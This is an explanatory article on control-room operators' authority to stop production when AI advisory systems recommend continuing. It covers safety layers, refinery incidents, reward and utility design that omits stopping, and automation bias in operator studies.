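# Operator authority to stop production when an automated system recommends continuing

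## Control rooms, shutdowns and what an override is

Operator authority to stop production is the power of the person at a plant's control console to slow, hold or shut down the process. Refineries, chemical plants, power stations and offshore platforms all rely on it, because a fault in any of them can grow into a fire or a toxic release faster than anyone outside the control room can respond. The pressure to keep running has traditionally come from managers, colleagues and customers, and software now adds to it. An advisory system, which is software that recommends actions or settings but leaves the decision to the operator, may recommend continuing just when the operator has begun to doubt that it is safe. Whether the operator then can and will stop the plant depends on the written rules, the equipment, how the advice appears on the screen, and what happened to the last operator who stopped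 the plant.

### The layers, from automatic control to emergency shutdown

A large plant usually has at least two or three operators in its central control room, according to *Control Rooms, Alarm and Utility Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Field operators walk the plant and talk to the control room operators by radio. Engineers also build in several layers of equipment, each meant to catch problems the previous one misses.

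In normal automatic control, the process control system reads pressures, temperatures, levels and flows, compares them with target values, and moves valves and pumps to correct any difference without human help. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says companies install these systems mainly for economic reasons. The system copes with ordinary disturbances, but a sudden blockage downstream can be too much for it. It can also break, and HSE does not accept claims that it will fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of running.

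When a measurement drifts past a set value, an alarm alerts the operator but does not correct the problem. The operator has to notice the alarm, work out the cause and act, and the plant then has to respond, all within the process safety time, the interval between the initial fault and the hazardous event. Too many alarms can make this safeguard fail. More than about ten in ten minutes counts as a flood, and Lundteigen cites a Norwegian silicon plant, Elkem Bremanger, that had 5,000 alarms a day before a new control room cut the number to below 140.

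The advisory system reads much the same instruments as the alarms, along with stored data from past operation. It may forecast an alarm or suggest a response to one, but it does not operate valves, so its advice has no effect if nobody is at the console. Expert systems, an older kind of advisory software, normally support operators, and HSE treats any use of them for direct control as novel enough to need its own risk assessment.

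Operators can combine what the screens show with a radio call, a smell that a colleague reports, or the memory of last week's repair, which none of this software does well. But they depend on the control system for most of what they see and most of what they can move, so the operator and the control system are not fully independent layers, as Lundteigen (2026) points out in *Safety Instrumented Systems*. HSE's guidance assumes that an operator who has to take a safety action will fail to take the correct one about one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a plant may claim a failure rate of one in a hundred.

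A safety trip shuts down a piece of equipment, without an operator, when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from normal control. On a typical pressure vessel, the alarm sounds at a "high" setting and the trip acts at a "high-high" setting above it. There is often a relief valve as a further backup, which opens under pressure alone, without electronics. Trips are idle nearly all the time, and their designers worry both that a trip will fail when it is needed and that it will act when nothing is wrong. Control's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* (2013) describes such spurious trips as not unsafe but a substantial drain on production and profit. Designers leave a margin between normal running and the trip limit, and the trip does nothing while the measurement stays within that margin.

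Emergency shutdown (ESD) acts on the whole facility. It closes isolation valves, stops the main generators and removes sources of ignition. Confirmed fire or gas detection can trigger it, as can a person pressing a button. Offshore oil and gas platforms commonly have several ESD levels. The highest is "abandon platform", and each level triggers the one below it, down to the ordinary process shutdown. In Norway, *§ 33 Emergency shutdown system*, from the offshore safety regulator Havtil, requires that people in the control centre can bring the facility to a safe condition independently of the programmable parts of the system. Control rooms under these rules therefore have a separate panel of emergency buttons, which should still work if the operator screens fail.

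### Kinds of stop, and who orders them

The ESD button is the most drastic of several ways to stop. Every site writes its own rules about who may use which, but the division of authority usually runs roughly like this:

| Kind of stop | What happens | Who usually orders it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | A batch or start-up sequence stays at its current step | Console operator |
| Reduced rate | The operator cuts the feed; the unit stays in production | Console operator, often on the shift manager's word |
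| Recirculation | The unit sends its product back to its own inlet, staying hot and full but delivering nothing | Console operator with the shift manager |
| Controlled shutdown | The crew takes the unit down in stages, often over hours | Shift manager; the site manager when the outage will be long or other units depend on it |
| ESD | Valves close and power goes off at once | Console operator, or anyone at a trigger station |

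Shutdown decisions are less tidy in practice than in the table. In a teaching text for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, Crawley recalls a leak-prone plant where each supervisor had completely different criteria for shutting down. *Willingness to act* (2016), a briefing note from the Energy Institute, a professional body, describes a shift manager on a batch process who twice shut down the entire plant because equipment had failed in one area. Intermediate storage would have let the rest keep producing, but the crew would then have been running the plant in an unusual state while also trying to fix the original fault. One person can also hold the formal authority while everybody looks to another to decide. In the case described in H2Tools' *Emergency Shutdown Authority Negated*, written procedures let the on-duty operator start an emergency shutdown without anyone's approval, but the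 operator still thought that a supervisor should decide.

A faster stop is not always safer. In a text on control rooms, Lundteigen warns that interrupting production at the wrong moment can make an upset more severe, and that once an ESD has cut the power, the control room can no longer see the status of field devices that ran on it. This is a good reason to have the milder stops available and to use them early. The Energy Institute similarly observes that cautious organisations investigate anomalies thoroughly and bring the plant to a safe state, short of shutting down, before they know exactly what is wrong.

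### Override and bypass

An override is an operator's decision to stop, slow or hold production against a system's recommendation to continue. The recommendation can be implicit. For example, an advisory system might forecast a dip in steam pressure and suggest cutting off steam to less important equipment so that the main compressor keeps running. An operator who shuts the unit down instead has overridden that recommendation.

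Plant engineers often use "override" to mean nearly the reverse. HSE, for example, uses "override management" to mean control over the disabling of safety trips. A clearer name for disabling a trip is a bypass. In August 2017, a bypass led to a fire at a Dutch refinery. A trip on a furnace cut off the burner gas whenever too little liquid flowed through the tubes. The company had programmed a timer that let operators suspend this protection for five minutes at a time. Operators thought five minutes was too short for the job, so they routinely used older manual switches in the field, outside the company's bypass procedure. During one such bypass, the flow stopped and the burners kept firing. A tube overheated and ruptured, and more than 100 tonnes of flammable liquid burned in the furnace. Nobody was hurt, but the unit was out of service for about a year. *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again*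 (2025), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), also reports that the refinery's technical staff later studied the timer and concluded that five minutes had been enough.

An override generally lowers the risk of an accident because it adds a stop that the automation would not have made, while a bypass raises the risk by removing a stop that it would have made. If an operator overrides wrongly, the plant loses some production, but a mistaken bypass can cause a furnace tube to burst. Shutting down has its own hazards, however, so an ill-timed override can also do harm.

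Bypasses have legitimate uses. Some units cannot start without one, and technicians who test a pressure sensor suspend its trip so that the test does not stop the plant. Many companies therefore require a hazard review and an authorised signature before anybody disables a trip. If they applied the same rule to an operator who overrides a recommendation to continue, because both actions are called overrides, the operator would need a review and a signature before stopping production.

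### Below the trip limits

Trips and emergency shutdown (ESD) systems respond to dangers that instruments can measure. A leak, for instance from an unnoticed crack, may begin while every reading is normal, and these systems will not respond until gas or fire reaches a detector.

The fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, on August 6, 2012, began with a leaking pipe, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015). At about 3:50 p.m. a field operator on routine rounds found a puddle 18 inches across beneath an insulated pipe that was dripping oil from 14 feet overhead. No valve could isolate the pipe from the running unit. The operator's supervisor and the shift team leader counted about 40 drips a minute and judged the leak serious but not bad enough for a shutdown. Around 5:00 p.m. the shift team leader went to the control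 room and told the console operator to cut the feed to the line by 5,000 barrels a day.

Forty drips come to perhaps two millilitres, and the pipe was carrying about 1,200 litres a minute. No flow meter in ordinary industrial use would register a loss that small, and no sensible designer would set a trip to catch it. But the oil was about 640°F (338°C), hot enough to catch fire on contact with air. When firefighters stripped the insulation to find the source, the leak grew into a spray. Several operations managers then decided to shut the unit down, but a shutdown takes hours, and the pipe ruptured well before it could be completed. The vapour cloud engulfed 19 people, all of whom survived, and ignited at about 6:30 p.m., moments after most of them had got out.

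People did the persuading in this case, with no advisory system involved, but something close to a data-based recommendation played a part. Inspectors told the group that thickness measurements, some only two months old, showed the pipe wall would last until the next major overhaul in 2016. Nobody had measured the section that failed, and the only evidence against the inspectors' view was a puddle. Software given the same inspection records and flow and pressure readings would presumably have reached the same view.

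### Advisory products in use in 2026

Honeywell, a large supplier of control systems, released its Experion Operations Assistant in spring 2026 after pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies. The product runs on top of Honeywell's control system, applies language models to site-specific data, and shows forecasts and suggested responses on the operator's existing screens. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports the pilots' main result, that predictions came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have sounded. *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant* (Payne, 2026) attributes that figure to the company. Ten minutes is long enough to shed steam or cut feed but much too short for the kind of controlled shutdown that Richmond needed, so the warning favours corrections that keep the unit running.

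A user's account is more mixed than the launch material. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports a talk about the pilot by Thomas Klein, a process control engineer at the refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, at Honeywell's own user conference. The software watched a delayed coker, a unit that cracks heavy residue into lighter products. Dips in steam pressure can trip a compressor and shut the plant down, and the software predicted them 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before. Operators had acted on at least two of its alerts, which is encouraging but a very small sample. A model of when to switch the coke drums reached 75% accuracy, but the refinery dropped it because switching also depended on conditions outside the model. Guidance on how to respond to alarms, covering more than 300 measurement points, was still under evaluation.

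Honeywell's sales brochure *Experion Operations Assistant* describes a system that shows operators only guidance that an expert or senior operator has approved. The brochure also describes a dashboard for managers that compares operating performance with the best the plant has ever achieved.

ControlRooms, a company in Austin, Texas, launched a rival product in September 2026 that divides the work among four AI agents. One looks for anomalies across thousands of instruments, another proposes fixes, a third logs what operators observe, and the last drafts the summary for the next shift. In a press release published by Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, the company says its software is used at over 30 plants and has added tens of millions of dollars in profit.

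The main selling point of both products is avoiding downtime. Chevron and TotalEnergies ran their pilots to minimise unplanned downtime, and ControlRooms promises to protect "production, margin, assets and people". The marketing also mentions safety, which is fair because preventing an upset also prevents the danger it would cause. But neither Honeywell's brochure nor ControlRooms' release mentions advice to shut down.

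Aker BP, a Norwegian oil company, plans a more thorough change at Yggdrasil, a group of fields more than 150 kilometres offshore. Operators in Stavanger will run its three platforms from land, and two of the platforms will normally have nobody aboard. Production has not begun, but Offshore's *Aker BP switches on power from shore for North Sea Yggdrasil project* reported that start-up was still on track for 2027. It is less clear how much AI will advise the crew on shore. Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, which supplies the platforms' control systems, writes in POWER that anomaly alerts and ranked lists of actions are to come, that the eventual ambition is a one-button start-up, and that humans keep final authority. ADIPEC's *Aker BP*, an article from an industry event, says AI-assisted shutdown and start-up sequences are already in trials.

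Havtil, the Norwegian regulator, audited the project in 2026 and noted that control from land changes the usual lines of responsibility. According to its full audit report, one aim was to check whether emergency shutdown (ESD) can still make the platforms safe when communications fail. Aker BP previously ran its Ivar Aasen platform from an office in Trondheim until 2024, when it decided to move control back offshore.

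Someone noticed the drip at Richmond while walking underneath it. Lundteigen writes that the sights, smells and sounds field operators notice have prevented many accidents, and that an unmanned plant must have sensors and cameras to replace those senses. If a leak on an unmanned platform is too small for that equipment to detect, the operator in Stavanger will not know about it until it has grown.

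## How an automated system comes to recommend continued production

Software can recommend continuing production without having compared it with stopping. Most methods for generating operating advice search for the best way to run the plant, so the result is always a way to run it. An economic optimiser searches for the most profitable settings, a learned controller for the moves that keep measurements near their targets, and an influence diagram for the action with the best average outcome. The clearest published examples come from research, mostly on simulated plants.

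### Optimisers that maximise margin

Every few hours or days, a real-time optimiser calculates which operating conditions would earn the most at current prices. It outputs them as set points, the target values that the control system holds. In an advisory installation, the operator sees the new set points and decides whether to enter them.

Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, studied such an optimiser on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, a raw material for glues and paints. Their profit formula, in dollars per second, comes to this:

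profit = product sales − fresh feed − cost of recycling gas and liquid − cost of treating purged streams

The profit calculation includes only income and expenses while the plant runs, and it leaves out fires and toxic releases. At the best settings, the simulated plant makes a profit of about $293 a second, or 7.4% of revenue. A stopped plant would earn nothing, so running at any profitable settings would score higher than stopping.

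The optimiser could not choose a stop, because a feed rate of zero was far outside the range it could search. Dake and colleagues let the feed rates move at most 30% either side of their best values, and the temperature at most 10%. They had good reason to set these limits, since they had trained their models on data covering exactly that range.

Safety enters the optimisation as limits. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes* (2013) treats these as hard constraints, which the optimiser should never cross because doing so could damage equipment or create a hazard. In one respect this protects better than putting a price on accidents, because no amount of profit can justify a violation. However, a limit only helps with a quantity that somebody measures or models. As long as the plant stays within its limits, a profit formula like the one above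 does not distinguish between a sound plant and one with a cracked pipe.

### Controllers that learn to hold set points

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. The software tries an action, usually on a simulator, receives a number called the reward, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used this method in an advisory system for a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their reward is

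r = −Σᵢ |yᵢ − yᵢ,sp|

where yᵢ is the measured value of variable i and yᵢ,sp is its set point. If one variable is 3 units above its set point and another is 2 units below, the reward is −5. The best possible reward is zero, with every variable exactly on target.

This formula favours production, even though it includes neither production nor profit, because the set points describe a running plant. After a shutdown, the flows fall to zero and the reactor cools. Unless somebody changed the set points, the controller would receive a penalty at every step until the plant was running again. In practice, this system does not choose between continuing and stopping, because its learned part has no "stop" action and only supplies a number for one controller, such as a nitrogen flow.

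The formaldehyde reward is a simple case of a common pattern. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) describe costs that penalise deviation from a target or energy use, with an added safety constraint that the plant must stay in a safe region with at least a stated probability. They warn that the usual framework for learning under constraints tends to satisfy them only on average, which is not good enough for most engineering systems.

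Some learned controllers encounter shutdowns in training but cannot order them. *Improved Exploring Starts by Kernel Density Estimation-Based State-Space Coverage Acceleration* (2021) assumes that breaking a limit triggers an emergency shutdown, which ends the training run and restarts the plant. A controller trained this way can learn to avoid conditions that lead to shutdown, but it cannot learn when to order one.

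A controller on real equipment had somewhat more freedom. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a controller that ran the heating network of a research factory, where "off" was one of three settings for the boiler and for each of two gas-fired generators. But to limit wear, a built-in rule kept a generator running for at least three hours once it had started, and the reward included penalties for stray temperatures and for training runs that ended early. Switching off one unit while another supplies the heat is also an ordinary way to economise, which is a different decision from shutting down the whole network because something seems wrong. When the storage temperature left its permitted range, a conventional controller took over.

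### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a map of causes, decisions and consequences, with probabilities on the links and a value, or utility, on each consequence. Abbas and colleagues used one to choose what to recommend, and the learned controller then filled in exact values. The diagram ranks each action a by its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σⱼ U(a, hⱼ) × P(hⱼ | ε)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the possible states of the plant, ε is the evidence from the instruments, P(hⱼ | ε) is the probability of state hⱼ given that evidence, and U(a, hⱼ) is the utility of taking action a when the plant is in state hⱼ. For each action, the software multiplies the utility in each state by the probability of that state and adds the results. It then recommends the action with the highest total.

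This formula can handle stopping if someone enters "stop" as an action and gives it utilities. Nobody did so for the formaldehyde system, judging by the account of its construction in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024). The paper's main model concerns a methanol tank that needs a steady supply of nitrogen to keep its pressure up. The operator can choose automatic or manual control, the set points for nitrogen flow and pump power, and the main or backup nitrogen supply. *Dynamic Influence Diagram-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Application for Decision Support* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2023), from the same project, gives a small worked example in which the options are ranges of nitrogen flow, from 0–1 up to 6–7 cubic metres an hour, each weighed against the chance of a low-pressure alarm.

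In one scenario, the automatic control of the nitrogen fails and the tank pressure drops. The diagram projects conditions ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps and recommends switching to manual with a flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The learned controller proposes 5.6, which the operator sees because it falls inside that range. If it had proposed 9, the operator would have seen only the range. This is a sensible check on a method that nobody can easily inspect, but both the number and the range are based on the plant continuing to run.

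If the diagram detects no anomaly, it advises the operator to monitor the plant. It comes closest to offering no solution in a scenario where a cooling fault can't be fixed from the control room, and it recommends calling the supervisor. A field operator then goes to repair the fault while the console operator holds the reactor temperature steady, with the stated aim of uninterrupted production. The supervisor could presumably order a stop, but the software would not have assessed that option.

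Abbas and colleagues also treated shutdown as a bad result. They list "plant shutdown" as a possible consequence alongside reactor overheating and separately from "safe state", and used it in labelling participants as having failed. That is reasonable when the task is to rescue a recoverable plant. But if a company used the same labels to train software to spot operator errors, the software would learn to classify a shutdown as an error.

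A more recent system could choose to stop. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) put general-purpose language models in charge of set points on a simulated chemical plant. The models acted directly instead of advising an operator, and one of their permitted actions was an orderly shutdown. None of the 156 episodes they supervised ended in one. The main measure of success counted an orderly shutdown as a failure, the same as a safety trip. This cannot have taught the models to avoid stopping, since they received no training on the task. A conventional controller had also already shown that all the dangerous scenarios were recoverable. However, three episodes did end in a trip, and a model that had carried out an orderly shutdown beforehand would have scored no better. A developer who used this score to choose between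 models would therefore have no reason to prefer one that shut the plant down before a trip.

### The stopping threshold

To compare stopping with continuing, one needs a cost for each way of being wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse a general choice between a safe action and a risky one, with examples from courts and medicine. Applied to a plant, their table of losses looks like this, where c1 is the cost of a needless stop and c2 the cost of an accident:

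| | Continuing would have been safe | Continuing would have led to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | c1 | 0 |
| Continue | 0 | c2 |

Let p be the probability that continuing leads to an accident. Stopping is needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × c1. The expected loss from continuing is p × c2. Stopping is therefore the better choice when

p × c2 > (1 − p) × c1

which rearranges to

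p > c1 / (c1 + c2)

The right-hand side is the stopping threshold. The running example is a unit where a needless stop costs $2 million and an accident costs $400 million, both round figures chosen for illustration. Its threshold is 2/402, or about 0.5%. An operator who thinks there is a 1% chance of an accident should stop, even though continuing would very probably be fine.

For simplicity, the table sets the cost of a justified stop at zero, but the plant loses production whether or not the danger was real. If a justified stop also costs $2 million, the threshold becomes c1/c2, which is 0.500% instead of 0.498%. The difference is negligible here because the accident costs 200 times as much as the stop.

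The assumption that stopping always prevents the accident matters more. At Richmond, the managers decided to shut down, but the pipe ruptured first. If stopping prevented only half of the accidents in the running example, the threshold would roughly double, to 1%. This is a reason to stop early, while stopping still works, or to choose a faster kind of stop. It is also a reason to define p clearly as the chance of an accident if the plant keeps running until somebody next reconsiders. A risk that is small over ten minutes can be large over a week, and a ten-minute forecast leaves out the rest of the week.

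### One plant, two probabilities

Suppose an advisory system includes stopping among its options, uses the right costs, and estimates p at 0.1%. The expected loss is then $0.4 million for continuing and almost $2 million for stopping, so the system is right, given its estimate, to recommend continuing.

The operator, meanwhile, has had a radio call about oil dripping from an insulated pipe. No instrument has registered it. Taking everything into account, including the system's reassuring estimate, the operator puts p at 2%:

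| | System, p = 0.1% | Operator, p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from continuing | $0.4 million | $8 million |
| Expected loss from stopping | $1.998 million | $1.96 million |
| Better choice | Continue | Stop |

The operator should stop. They agree with the system about the costs and about the arithmetic, and the whole difference comes from the leak.

The system's estimate of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and the operator's 2% means odds of 1 to 49, so the operator is treating the leak as evidence that multiplies the odds of an accident by about twenty. Multiplying them by five would have been enough to reach the threshold, so the operator could be overestimating the danger several times over and still be right to stop. Operators can be wrong by more than that, however. If the drip turns out to be condensed steam, it may hardly change the odds, and a quick check by someone in the field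 could be more useful than any calculation, provided the check is safe.

McLaughlin and Spiess build this split in knowledge into their model. In their simplest example, the human and the machine each receive a different number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad whenever the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If the human's number is 0.7 and the machine's is 0.4, the outcome is certain to be bad, but an estimate based only on the machine's number would put the chance at 40%. Better calculation would not close that gap, because the machine does not have the human's number.

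The number an advisory system is missing may already be in the plant's data. In one of Alhazmi's tests, the software had to change the product to a new grade. The language model received the target and the current measurement side by side, but not the difference between them, and in all three runs of one scenario it did nothing. When the summary included the difference, the model made the correction every time. So the advice can omit a hazard because no sensor measures it, or because nobody thought to put the measurement into a form the software uses.

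### Other ways to get a wrong "continue"

An estimate of p also depends on the data the software learned from, and serious accidents are rare enough that most plants have no examples of their own. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that chemical processes often cannot supply enough experimental data to train a learned controller, and that detailed simulations can take too much computation to fill the gap. An accident-free record gives weaker support for continuing than it may seem to. A situation must come up about 600 times without an accident before one can be 95% confident that p is below 0.5%, and that assumes the situations really were alike. A plant that has seen a particular combination of faults four times has almost no statistical evidence about whether p is above or below the threshold.

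Accurate predictions on past data do not guarantee good recommendations. The models that Dake and colleagues trained reproduced the vinyl acetate plant's measurements accurately and passed the usual validation checks, but most recommended the wrong operating point. In the worst cases, following the advice lost just over 30% of the attainable profit with models that had some chemistry built in, and over 50% with models that learned everything from data. These errors concerned profit, and they occurred under unusually favourable conditions, with training data on all sides of the best operating point. It would be surprising if such models did better on accidents missing from their data, and Dake and colleagues say that purely data-driven models degrade rapidly outside their training range.

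A faulty instrument can produce the same wrong advice even when the model is sound. If a level gauge sticks at its set point while the vessel fills, that variable contributes an error of exactly zero to the formaldehyde reward, which is the best possible score. The influence diagram has some protection because it flags a conflict when readings are unlikely to occur together, meaning that their combined probability is lower than the product of their separate probabilities. It then looks for a fault that would explain the readings. But the faults that Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe it finding in the nitrogen system are in the controls, the valve and the supply, and don't include a flow meter giving false readings.

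Alhazmi's system also compared related instruments with each other, but the tests included no artificial sensor faults, so they show little about how well that works. The software checked proposed actions on a simulator that had no access to the true disturbance, and in the tests, actions that passed this check sometimes contributed to a later trip.

Leaving the cost of the accident out of the utility sets c2 to zero. The threshold becomes c1/c1, or 100%, so the software would never recommend stopping, however likely the accident. Counting only part of the cost also raises the threshold, but by less. Suppose the company in the running example counts repairs and lost production, at $50 million, but leaves out deaths, injuries and harm to the neighbours. The threshold rises from 0.5% to 3.8%. Even if the system had full data on the leak and estimated p at 2%, as the operator does, it would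 still recommend continuing.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues did include accident costs, and put a tank explosion at about $1 million, which may be fair for the tank. With a needless stop at $2 million, the threshold would be 67%, although a plant with such a small potential accident might also be much cheaper to stop. The threshold depends on the ratio between the two costs, and somebody has to choose that ratio. Lademann and colleagues point out that many goals in running an energy system, such as security of supply, have no direct price, so designers have to give them weights. In the heating network, the designers based their weights on the existing rule-based control. This keeps the new system close to accepted practice, including any errors in it.

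Finally, an optimiser tends to push a plant towards its limits, because if profit rises with temperature or feed rate, the most profitable permitted setting is at the limit. In a worked example in *ARRTOC* (2023), a paper on making optimisers more robust, the best operating point sits where three limits meet. Alhazmi's simulations show a milder form of this. Reactor pressure peaked at an average of 2,797 kilopascals under the conventional controller, which was tuned for the plant's economics, and 2,774 under the main language model. The trip was set at 3,000. The language model got its slightly larger margin by feeding in about 19% less of one reactant. Alhazmi treats the lost production as a problem to fix, and suggests an instruction to restore throughput once the plant is safe.

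Running near a limit can be safe, because engineers set limits with some margin and can add more before the optimiser starts its search. But they choose the limit for equipment in a known condition, and the limit stays the same when a pipe corrodes in a section nobody has measured.

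## What a recommendation does to the operator's own judgement

When software wrongly recommends continuing, the plant depends on the operator to judge the danger differently. The running example assumed that the operator would listen to the radio call about dripping oil, weigh it properly and understand the plant well enough to see what it meant. Advice on a screen can make each of these less likely. An operator affected in this way keeps quiet because they believe the plant is safe, not because they fear blame. Leaving the final decision to a person does not prevent this. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, makes this point about systems that only support human decisions.

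### Skipped checks and discounted signs

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice. For example, an operator might keep the feed rate up because the software recommends it, despite a worrying pressure reading. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the aid did not flag. The operator might never look at the pressure reading because no alert appeared. Researchers found both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks well before modern AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two explanations: people overlook the cues that something is wrong, or they regard the system as a better judge than themselves.

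An operator with advice on the screen has less reason to open other displays, study trends or ask a field operator to take a look. If the advice is good, most of the skipped checks would have found nothing. A simple formula gives the cost of skipping them. Let m be the share of hazards that the software misses, c the share of cases in which the operator still makes an independent check, and d the chance that such a check finds a hazard that is there. The share of hazards that both of them miss is

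missed = m × (1 − c × d)

Suppose the software misses 10% of hazards and an operator's check finds 90% of them, which roughly matches the one-in-ten failure rate HSE assumes for operators. If the operator always checks, the two together miss 1%. If the operator checks half the time, they miss 5.5%, which is still less than the 10% an operator would miss alone.

The result is very different for a leak that no instrument registers. The software misses every such leak, so m is 100% and every skipped check increases the danger. An operator who always checks misses 10% of these leaks, and one who checks half the time misses 55%. The formula assumes that operators skip checks at random, but a good operator would skip the least useful ones first.

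Operators can also notice a contrary sign and give it too little weight. In the running example, news of the leak raised the operator's estimate from the system's 0.1% to 2%. Suppose seeing "continue" on the screen makes the same operator more inclined to believe that the drip is condensed steam, so the news raises their estimate only to 0.4%. They then compare the costs correctly and still keep the plant running, because 0.4% is just under the 0.5% threshold.

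The operator should give the system's estimate some weight, and in the example they already did so by starting from 0.1%. Using the estimate again as a reason to doubt the leak would be a mistake, because it would count the same evidence twice. The software has no data on the pipe, so it cannot help determine whether the drip is oil or water.

People seem to rely on advice most when a case is unclear. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that users may ignore a prediction when the data point strongly one way, but rely on it more when the data conflict or the case is moderately severe. The drip at Richmond, which supervisors judged serious but not bad enough for a shutdown, was such a case. Reliance also grows with the number of variables. The surveyed studies counted twelve variables as high complexity, and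 a refinery has thousands of instruments.

### Long monitoring and fading skill

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what the plant is doing and where it is heading. Operators maintain it partly by handling the plant, so it can fade when automation does most of the work. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, describe the usual pattern, in which operators spend long periods monitoring, become disengaged, and are suddenly needed when the automation fails. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people give less attention to whatever automation is handling. That would apply to conscientious operators too.

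An advisory system may weaken an operator's judgement even though, unlike automatic control, it leaves the operator to act, because the operator can enter a suggested setting without working out why it is right. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on office tasks in which people helped by fluent language models thought they understood a great deal but learned the least. This is a concern for newer control-room products, such as Honeywell's, that use language models to explain what is happening.

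Manual skill can fade too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they began working with it. This is only one study, and it concerns a very different job. Plant operators get less practice than doctors who read scans every day, because they learn to handle upsets mainly from upsets, which are rare. Software that prevents most upsets would give operators even less practice for the rest.

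Short trials cannot detect these slow changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, split the effect of advice into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the difference in performance between people getting advice for the first time and people who have never had it. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have had advice all along and those first-time users. Suppose, for illustration, that operators without advice handle 70% of upsets correctly, first-time users 80%, and operators with a year of daily use 72%. The immediate effect is +10 percentage points and the habituation effect is −8, so the total is +2. A company that ran a one-day trial would see only the 10-point gain.

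Wang and Baiocchi also define a "skilling effect", which compares people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it. If the experienced users handled only 60% of upsets while the software was down, this effect would be −10 points, and the plant would be worse off than if it had never installed the system. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, over half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

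### The formaldehyde-plant experiments

Amazu and colleagues tested the advisory system for the simulated formaldehyde plant on 92 volunteers. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process, and their average age was 25. The researchers split them into four groups of 23, with more support in each group than in the one before:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
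|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsorted | Paper | No |
| 2 | Prioritised | Paper | No |
| 3 | Prioritised | On screen | No |
| 4 | Prioritised | On screen | Yes |

The AI detected faults early, showed participants what might follow, and gave them a shortened procedure that changed with the state of the plant. Groups 3 and 4 differed only in this advice, so comparing them shows what it added. After exclusions, each of these two groups had 21 people.

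Every participant faced three faults. In the easiest, the methanol tank's automatic pressure control failed. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed, and participants had to switch to a slow-starting backup while adjusting the pump to protect the tank pressure. The hardest was a cooling fault that only a field operator could repair. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes amid a flood of alarms.

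The table shows how Group 4, with the AI, compared with Group 3. "No difference" means no statistically significant difference.

| Measure | Pressure control fault | Nitrogen supply fault | Cooling fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Shorter | Shorter | No difference |
| Time to clear the main alarm | Shorter | Shorter | Not applicable |
| Number of alarms | Fewer | Fewer | No difference |
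| Closeness to the prescribed setting | No difference | Closer | No difference |
| Severity of the outcome | No difference | Less severe | No difference |
| Alarms acknowledged | Fewer | No difference | More |
| Error rate | No difference | No difference | No difference |

The AI group was clearly faster on the two tank faults, partly because the software could point to a fault before the alarm sounded. But the group did not make fewer errors in any scenario. In the easiest scenario, nearly everyone succeeded with or without advice, so there was almost no room for improvement.

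The hardest scenario left plenty of room for improvement. Amazu and colleagues fitted two statistical models to the data, with conflicting results on whether the AI helped there. The estimated chance of success was 31% with the AI and 36% without it in one model, and 45% and 43% in the other. Groups of 21 are also too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Prioritising the alarms did help with the cooling fault, where Group 2 had a significantly lower error rate than Group 1. The advice therefore made the least measurable difference when participants had many alarms and couldn't repair the fault themselves, which is also when a real operator would be most likely to consider stopping.

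Abbas and colleagues examined how people used the advice by comparing 47 participants with and without the AI. Their analysis draws on the same dataset and seems to reuse Groups 3 and 4, so it should not count as a second experiment. Eye tracking showed that, during critical alarms, people with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. They also opened fewer plant displays. Both results fit the idea that advice reduces independent checking, although someone who already has the right answer also has less need to search.

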